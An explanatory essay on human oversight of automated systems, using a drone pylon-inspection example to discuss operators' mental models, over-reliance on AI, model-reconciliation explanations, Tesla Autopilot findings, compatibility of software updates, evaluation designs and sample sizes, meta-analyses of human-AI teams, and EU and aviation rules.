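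Reading a display also takes time away from the work. In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, Scali and Macredie imagine a navigation program that shows a driver every point to visit. When points arrive too fast for the driver to keep up, the program switches to showing the next point and the areas where the others are densest. The switch only helps if the driver has practised with both views. Scali and Macredie had not yet tested the idea, but it would suit an operator with several drones, who may have time to see which ones are in glare but not to read the confidence attached to every photograph.

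### Explanations and over-reliance

Showing people a machine's reasons may not help them spot its mistakes, though designers often hope it will. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had people classify the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and people who saw them did no better with the AI's help than people who saw only its confidence.

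One reply is that these explanations were too hard to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit. Across five studies with 731 participants, mostly using mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the task alone. An explanation can do this only if it gives the person something to verify.

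This works for only one of the drone's two kinds of error. When the drone reports damage, it can circle the supposed crack so the operator can check that spot. Missing a crack is more dangerous, but when the drone reports that a pylon is sound, it has nothing to circle, and the operator has to search the whole photograph. In that case, telling the operator that the sun was behind the pylon is probably more useful than explaining how the software reached its conclusion.

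### Model reconciliation

Explanations can also correct an operator's beliefs about how the machine plans. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that a plan can look foolish to someone with a different model of the task. Their example is a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. To a person who doesn't know this, tucking in the arm looks like a waste of time. The person's model differs from the robot's in three details, but the person only needs to learn one of them, that moving requires a tucked arm.

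Model reconciliation is the search for the smallest such correction. Let $M_r$ be the machine's model of the task and $M_h$ the operator's, each written as a set of statements. The machine has a plan $\pi$ that is the cheapest in $M_r$ but not in $M_h$. The algorithm looks for a corrected model $\hat{M}$ that differs from $M_h$ in as few statements as possible and in which the plan is now the cheapest:

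$$\min_{\hat{M}} |\hat{M}\,\Delta\,M_h| \quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi,\hat{M}) = C^{\ast}(\hat{M}).$$

$\Delta$ is the set of statements on which two models differ, $C(\pi,\hat{M})$ is the cost of the plan, and $C^{\ast}(\hat{M})$ is the cost of the best plan. The search starts with the operator's model, changes one statement at a time to match the machine's, and stops when the plan makes sense.

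Suppose the drone photographs a pylon from the shaded side, which takes 3 minutes. The operator thinks a 2-minute pass on the sunny side would do. The drone's software has three facts that the operator lacks:

- A: glare spoils photographs taken from the sunny side.
- B: a pass beneath the wires avoids the glare and takes 2.5 minutes.
- C: the drone is not allowed to fly beneath the wires.

| Facts the operator learns | Best plan in the operator's model |
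|---|---|
| None | Sunny side, 2 minutes |
| A | Shaded side, 3 minutes |
| A and B | Beneath the wires, 2.5 minutes |
| A and C | Shaded side, 3 minutes |
| A, B and C | Shaded side, 3 minutes |

Fact A is the smallest explanation that works, but if the operator later hears about fact B from a colleague, the drone's plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further fact can undo it. The smallest monotonic explanation here is facts A and C together. Designers have to decide whether monotonicity is worth adding a sentence about fact C.

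The basic method assumes that the software knows what the operator believes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes ways to relax this assumption, such as working with a partly known model or learning from users' feedback which explanations they need. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites studies with map-based problems in which users understood such explanations and considered them necessary, but understanding a plan is different from catching its errors.

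Reconciliation also moves the operator's model towards the machine's, which may itself be wrong. If the drone's software had no record of glare and chose the sunny side, reconciliation would aim to replace the operator's correct belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the person to object and have the machine's model changed instead. Limiting explanations to independently tested facts would also be sensible. Even then, the smallest correction leaves every other false belief in place, including ones that will matter on the next flight.

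### Driver assistance

In partially automated cars, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Simulator research for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that drivers with a better understanding of adaptive cruise control responded faster in situations it couldn't handle. Another of the foundation's studies followed drivers through their first six months with the technology. Their understanding improved, but some remained confident in false beliefs.

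A system's name and introduction also affect what drivers expect. In a 2020 experiment for the foundation, Jeremiah Singer and James Jenness introduced the same partially automated system to two groups. They called it "AutonoDrive" for one group and described mostly what it could do, but called it "DriveAssist" for the other and described mostly its limits. The first group was more likely to overestimate the system. Since the name and the briefing changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

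The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, found a similar problem on real roads when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot. It closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes, and set aside about half for reasons such as missing data. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
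- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering.

The last group suggests mode confusion, although crash records can't show what each driver believed. The regulator concluded that there was a critical gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It also objected to the name, which suggests the driver is not in control.

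Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more warnings and checks on the driver's attention. The regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough, partly because updated cars had crashed. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Since 2023, California law has prohibited names and advertising that would make a reasonable person think a partially automated car drives itself. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name of its Full Self-Driving system in 2024. In December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had misled consumers. In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid a 30-day suspension of its sales licence.

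A more modest name may remove one false belief, but drivers can't learn from it where the system fails. Drivers who take "Supervised" literally have to pay the same attention on an empty motorway as at a confusing junction. They have to watch continuously for rare failures, which Bainbridge thought people do badly.

### When an update makes a correct belief false

Suppose the drone's maker releases a new version that is wrong in 5% of glare photographs instead of 20%. It also has a new weakness. In clear light, 40 of the 160 photographs in a shift show wet steel, and its error rate on these rises from 1% to 12.5%. The drone now makes 8.2 errors a shift instead of 9.6, so the maker can truthfully advertise an improvement. With a catch rate of 90%, these are the errors left after checking:

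| What the operator checks | Minutes spent | Errors left, old version | Errors left, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Glare | 20 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Wet steel | 20 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| Both | 40 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

An operator who keeps checking glare will let through more than twice as many errors as before. The checks will now find about 2 errors a shift instead of 7, so the drone will seem much better and the operator may decide to check even less. Even an operator who knows about the change can't get back to 2.4 errors in 20 minutes, because the remaining errors are more spread out.

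Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion to their work on the assembly-line game. They showed that a more accurate version of an AI can make the team perform worse if it errs in places where people have learned to rely on it. They also examined predictions of reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, and found that ordinary retraining does not reliably preserve the old version's correct answers. Their compatibility score measures how well an update does so:

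$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}.$$

If the two versions' errors are independent within each condition, the drone's update scores about 96% overall but 87.5% on wet steel. The maker should therefore compute a separate score for each condition.

Developers can also train for compatibility, as Bansal and colleagues do by adding a penalty to the training objective for errors on cases that the old version got right. A larger penalty preserves more of the old behaviour but can reduce the gain in accuracy, and the developer chooses the balance. Compatibility matters less for a drone whose operators are about to retrain than for a car that installs updates overnight.

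Before a release, the maker can apply a stricter test based on what operators do. In the earlier example, where an error lost 10 minutes, a check was worthwhile if the error rate was above 5.6%. If the rate rises above that threshold in a condition operators leave unchecked, the maker should warn them. The rate for wet steel is now above it, at 12.5%, and the rate for glare has fallen just below it, so the operator should now check when the steel is wet and could stop checking when there is glare. Testing the machine on photographs of wet steel would probably reveal the problem quickly, since 23 photographs have a 95% chance of producing at least one error.

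A useful release note would list what improved, what got worse, and what the operator should do differently: "Findings in glare are now right 95% of the time, up from 80%. Findings on wet steel are right 87.5% of the time, down from 99%. Check findings on wet steel instead of those in glare." A note that mentioned just "improved accuracy" would only encourage the operator to check less.

Some operators won't read the note, and others will keep checking glare out of habit. A short retraining session could use the method of Mozannar and colleagues, which looks for cases where people's existing habits lead to the worst results. If the developers ran it on the new version with the habits operators had formed on the old one, it should select lessons about wet steel and skip what hasn't changed. Nobody appears to have tested the method this way, and the developers would need new test data for every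 major release.

An operator's model can change while the machine's stays the same. Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, describe an air-defence team whose new tactics are to ignore aircraft not heading towards friendly forces. The software still follows the old doctrine and sends a plane to identify every aircraft it can reach, so the operator has to keep overruling it even though it is working as designed. Whoever changes the operators' instructions therefore has to check whether the software needs the same change and, if it does, tell the operators what to expect until it is updated.

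## Judging whether checking and errors have fallen

Suppose the drone's operators take a lesson about glare, and their checking time then falls from 100 minutes a shift to 20. They may be checking only the 40 photographs taken in glare, which leaves 2.4 errors. Or they may have become complacent and be giving all 200 photographs a six-second glance. If a glance catches 20% of errors, 7.7 get through. Checking time is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who records only that can't tell whether the operators learned where to check or became complacent.

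### What to measure

An evaluator needs separate measures of the operator's model of the machine, their reliance on it, the oversight burden and the outcome.

To measure the model, the evaluator can ask operators what the drone will do next in various situations and how often it will be wrong in each condition, then compare their answers, condition by condition, with the drone's test results. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) applies item response theory, a method from educational testing, to people's beliefs about an AI's abilities. In its simplest form, the theory gives the chance of a right answer as

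$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}},$$

where $a$ is ability and $d$ is the difficulty of the question. For the drone, $a-d$ is about 4.6 in clear light (99% right) and 1.4 in glare (80%). An operator who expects 99% in both conditions underestimates the difficulty of glare by 3.2 units.

Operators don't always act on what they know, so the evaluator also has to measure reliance, using the failure region to define it:

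$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{findings in the region accepted unchecked}}{\text{all findings in the region}},$$

$$\text{under-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{findings elsewhere checked or rejected}}{\text{all findings elsewhere}}.$$

These rates count a glance as a check, so they don't measure the quality of the check. Burden includes checking time, the number of interruptions and the operator's own rating of workload. The outcome is the number of errors that get through. That number also falls in an overcast week or if operators go back to checking everything.

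| What the operator does | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Minutes | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything carefully | 0% | 100% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Glances at everything | 0% | 100% | 20 | 7.7 |
| Checks glare | 0% | 0% | 20 | 2.4 |
| Checks wind | 80% | 20% | 20 | 7.9 |

The operator who glances at everything and the one who checks wind spend the same time checking and leave about the same number of errors, but the first needs to look longer and the second needs a false belief corrected. We can distinguish them by their reliance rates.

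In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a 2021 briefing for the Pentagon's testing office, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues likewise warn that mission outcomes alone can't reveal a team's vulnerabilities. They divide measures into capability (what the team can do), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (what results). In their example, a drone searches a collapsed building for survivors, a robot pulls them out and a medic treats them. Even if everyone survives, the drone may have searched badly and been lucky.

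### A test with known failures

To find out whether the lesson works, the evaluator can compare operators who take it with operators who don't:

1. Engineers record five shifts of flights over pylons that inspectors have also examined up close. At the drone's usual error rates, the recordings contain about 40 wrong findings in glare and 8 in clear light. If there are fewer, the engineers plant some.
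2. The evaluator randomly assigns half of the operators to the lesson. The others get an equally long session on general operation, so that the groups differ only in what they learn.
3. Everyone works through the recordings while also doing a second task, because people catch far more failures when monitoring is their only job.
4. Software records every check, correction and interruption. Operators answer the questions about the drone only at the end, since a question about glare could remind them to look for it.
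5. The evaluator compares checking time and errors together, using a rule for success that was fixed beforehand.
6. Some weeks later, a shorter test shows whether the effect has lasted.

The known errors in clear light show what the lesson costs outside the failure region it teaches, where trained operators will probably miss more. That is acceptable if the gain in glare is larger. With $u_g$ and $u_c$ as the shares of errors that operators miss in glare and in clear light, the errors left per shift are

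$$8u_g + 1.6u_c.$$

If the lesson cuts $u_g$ from 50% to 30% but raises $u_c$ from 50% to 70%, errors still fall from 4.8 to 3.5 per shift.

The lesson clearly succeeds if both checking time and errors fall. If checking time falls but errors rise, the result depends on how serious an error is relative to the time saved, so the evaluator should publish both figures and let readers weigh them. The evaluator should also report the result for the drone working alone, which takes no checking time and leaves 9.6 errors, because an operator's checking is wasted if it doesn't bring errors below that number.

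### How many operators the test needs

Suppose the lesson would be worth having if it cut the share of glare errors that operators miss from 50% to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.5(0.5)+0.3(0.7)]}{(0.5-0.3)^2} \approx 90$$

independent errors. Errors seen by the same operator aren't independent, because a careful person catches most of them and a careless one misses most. If $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between operators, $m$ errors seen by one person are worth only

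$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 40 glare errors that each operator sees are worth about 4.5, so each group needs about 20 operators. If each saw only 8 errors, the groups would need about 27. Recruiting more people therefore helps much more than showing the same people more errors.

Checking time needs its own calculation. If it varies between operators with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, detecting a 10-minute reduction takes

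$$2(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\tfrac{15}{10}\right)^2 \approx 36$$

operators in each group. But a test that has an 80% chance of detecting each effect may have only a 64% chance of detecting both. Raising each chance to 90% brings the chance of detecting both to about 81%. It takes 48 operators per group, or 96 in all.

With 96 drone operators, the test would also measure the lesson's effect on missed errors in clear light to within roughly 10 percentage points. The values for $\rho$ and the standard deviation are guesses, and the evaluator should replace them with estimates from a small pilot study. Few companies can spare that many operators. A smaller test can still be useful, but finding no significant rise in errors wouldn't prove that the lesson did no harm.

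### What studies find overall

The best-known summary of research on human teams is DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, a meta-analysis of 65 studies. Team cognition, which covers shared mental models and knowledge of who knows what, correlated at 0.38 with performance after correcting for unreliable measures. The correlation was 0.31 when studies measured performance objectively, for instance by a simulation score, and 0.44 when people rated it. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted a gap, partly because raters may give a team credit for signs of shared understanding. Supervisors asked whether the drone lesson worked could overrate it for the same reason.

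The meta-analysis also separated agreement between members' models from the accuracy of those models. Accuracy had a slightly higher correlation with performance (0.34, against 0.30 for agreement), but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. These are correlations, and success may help a team develop a shared model as well as result from one.

*The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork: a continuation* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) updated the 2010 analysis with a larger set of studies and confirmed the overall link. It found that performance was more closely related to knowledge that members have in common than to knowledge divided among members who know who knows what, reversing the 2010 result. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a meta-analysis of 107 studies, found that team cognition matters most when a team's composition, leadership, structure and technology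 do little to support performance. If that also holds for people and machines, a lesson about glare will help less when the drone already gives good warnings.

Results for people working with AI are less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, using Hedges' $g$ to express the differences between groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person ($g = -0.54$), but it beat both when the person was better ($g = 0.46$).

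Two tasks from a single study in Vaccaro and colleagues' data show the pattern. The AI alone was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for the two together. The AI was also right 73% of the time at classifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems the team analysed. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to person and machine in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

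The average depends on which studies are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, found a loss again. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$), but in the 171 results that included the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone ($g = -0.35$). Results were better when person and AI divided the work, though other differences between the experiments could explain this. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage.

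These averages don't show that an accurate mental model is useless. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 analysis, argues that people can't adapt how they work with an AI if an experiment does little to help them learn, and calls for experiments that build in learning and test it. The analyses also compare task performance and usually leave out how much of the person's time working with the AI saved or used, so a human–AI pair that made slightly more errors than a careful expert but took a tenth of the time would count as a loss.

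Direct evidence about common models is scarce. Srivastava and colleagues found few studies that try to quantify how shared mental models develop in teams of people and machines, or what effect they have. They attribute this partly to how hard it is to define the machine's model and to elicit what it has in common with the human's. In human teams, researchers often ask members to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, then use a program called Pathfinder to turn the ratings into networks and compare them, but a drone cannot provide such ratings. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI, and finds that they use the term differently and measure the models by different methods. Most experiments also take place outside real work settings. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a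 review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of them done in laboratories.

For a drone, comparing predictions avoids the problem of concept ratings. The operator and the software can each estimate how often the drone's findings are right in glare and how often the operator catches the drone's errors in glare. The evaluator can then compare both sets of estimates with the test results.

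### Shared knowledge or interaction

Research on shared mental models assumes that what team members know explains how well they perform. Nancy Cooke and colleagues argued in 2013 that team cognition lies instead in the members' interactions. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) calls this a promising direction. In a large team spread over many places, each person sees only part of the situation, so success depends on how they coordinate what they know. On this view, an operator's score on a quiz about glare matters less than whether the drone's warning arrives in time.

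Meta-analyses offer some support for both sides. Grote and Kozlowski (2023), in the supplement to *Teamwork doesn't just happen*, report a correlation of 0.42 between information sharing and team performance, about as high as the one for team cognition. But DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that team behaviour and cohesion together explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and that adding cognition raised this to 18.4%. Shared knowledge therefore seems to be more than a by-product of working together well. A supporter of Cooke could reply that a general score for teamwork misses the timing and pattern of messages, where the interactive theory locates team cognition.

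Correlations are unlikely to separate the effects of shared knowledge and interaction, because interaction builds shared knowledge, which then guides interaction. An experiment could separate them by varying the lesson and the drone's glare warning independently. With 96 operators, 24 would get both, 24 only the lesson, 24 only the warning and 24 neither. If the warning reduced errors and the lesson made no difference with or without it, that would support the interactive view for this task. Detecting whether the lesson and the warning reinforce each other would take about four times as many operators as detecting an equally large effect of either one.

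In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) study people and software agents who work together through shared files over weeks. A plan can stay in the files after the team has changed its mind, and an agent may go on following it. Everyone then has access to the same information but no longer agrees on what it means for the work. Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team builds an understanding, acts on it, drifts apart and rebuilds it. They want systems to prompt the rebuilding when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. Their framework combines stored knowledge with the interaction that keeps it current, but it draws on two small team studies and their own experience, and nobody has tested it yet.

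### Whether a machine can share a mental model

Some researchers doubt that a machine can take part in shared understanding at all. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, argue that such systems can't develop shared situation awareness with people because they lack three things:

- requisite variety, which means having enough different responses to match the situations that can arise;
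- the ability to reason counterfactually, about what would happen if things were different;
- an algedonic feedback loop, a signal akin to pain or pleasure that shows when something important is going wrong or right.

They conclude that sharing information isn't enough, since two parties can receive the same information and interpret it differently.

One reply is to claim less about what machines understand. Lindley and colleagues use "understands" only as shorthand for what an agent stores and how it acts. They distinguish between human mental models, machine representations and observable compatibility of action. Wojton and colleagues set a practical standard, counting a machine as a teammate if it pursues the same goal as the person, affects the situation and coordinates its actions with theirs. Team members need not have identical knowledge, but their knowledge must allow them to work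 together. A common mental model in this sense requires compatible and accurate predictions, which an evaluator can test without deciding whether the drone understands anything.

The point about counterfactuals also seems too strong for machines in general. A planner that simulates flights past the sunny and shaded sides of a pylon compares what would happen under each choice, within the limits of its model of the world. Humr and colleagues offer a conceptual argument, with no experiment to show where shared awareness breaks down.

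Their objection is more convincing for new situations. An operator and a drone may predict each other perfectly on ordinary flights but fail to do so when a crane stands where the map shows open ground. The operator can work out what the crane is for and where it might swing, while the software may have no category for it. An evaluator should therefore include some situations that neither the lesson nor the software's training covered, and report those results separately.

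### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires some of what a common mental model needs. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its limitations and foreseeable circumstances that may affect its performance. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

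A 2026 amendment postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain hiring systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety legislation, but future rules under that legislation must take the Act's requirements into account.

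Neither article sets a required catch rate or a limit on errors. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the legal meaning of effective oversight is still unclear. They worry that companies will mention a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe, without showing what that person sees, when they can intervene or whether their involvement makes any difference. A maker who gives the drone's operator a stop button and a warning about over-reliance can point to both under Article 14, but would still need a test with known failures to provide evidence that the operator catches errors in glare.

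Aviation rules require predictability more directly. Under section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness standards for large aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration adopted in 2013, the equipment that flight crews use must behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" where it matters to the crew's work. The crew must also be able to intervene in a way that suits the task, and the equipment must, as far as practicable, help them manage foreseeable errors in using it. An autothrottle that silently stops protecting the speed would be hard to reconcile with this rule, but the Boeing 777 was approved in the 1990s, before the rule was adopted.

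MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, offers non-binding guidance for military and other government systems. Its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) turns published research into general requirements under ten themes. These include predictability, common ground and calibrated trust, which means that operators know when they can rely on the machine and when it needs more oversight. Developers adapt the requirements to their own system by interviewing experienced operators, analysing the notes and writing specific requirements.

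The guide recommends three to five interviews for each role as a bare minimum. With three interviews, developers have about an even chance of missing a false belief that one operator in five holds.

McDermott and colleagues include a heading on preventing under- and over-reliance, but a developer still has to turn that aim into a testable requirement. For the drone, the requirement might be that, after training, operators catch at least 80% of known errors in glare and spend no more than 25 minutes a shift on checks, while also doing their usual second task. Operators can't meet both limits by glancing at everything, which misses too many errors, or by checking everything carefully, which takes too long.
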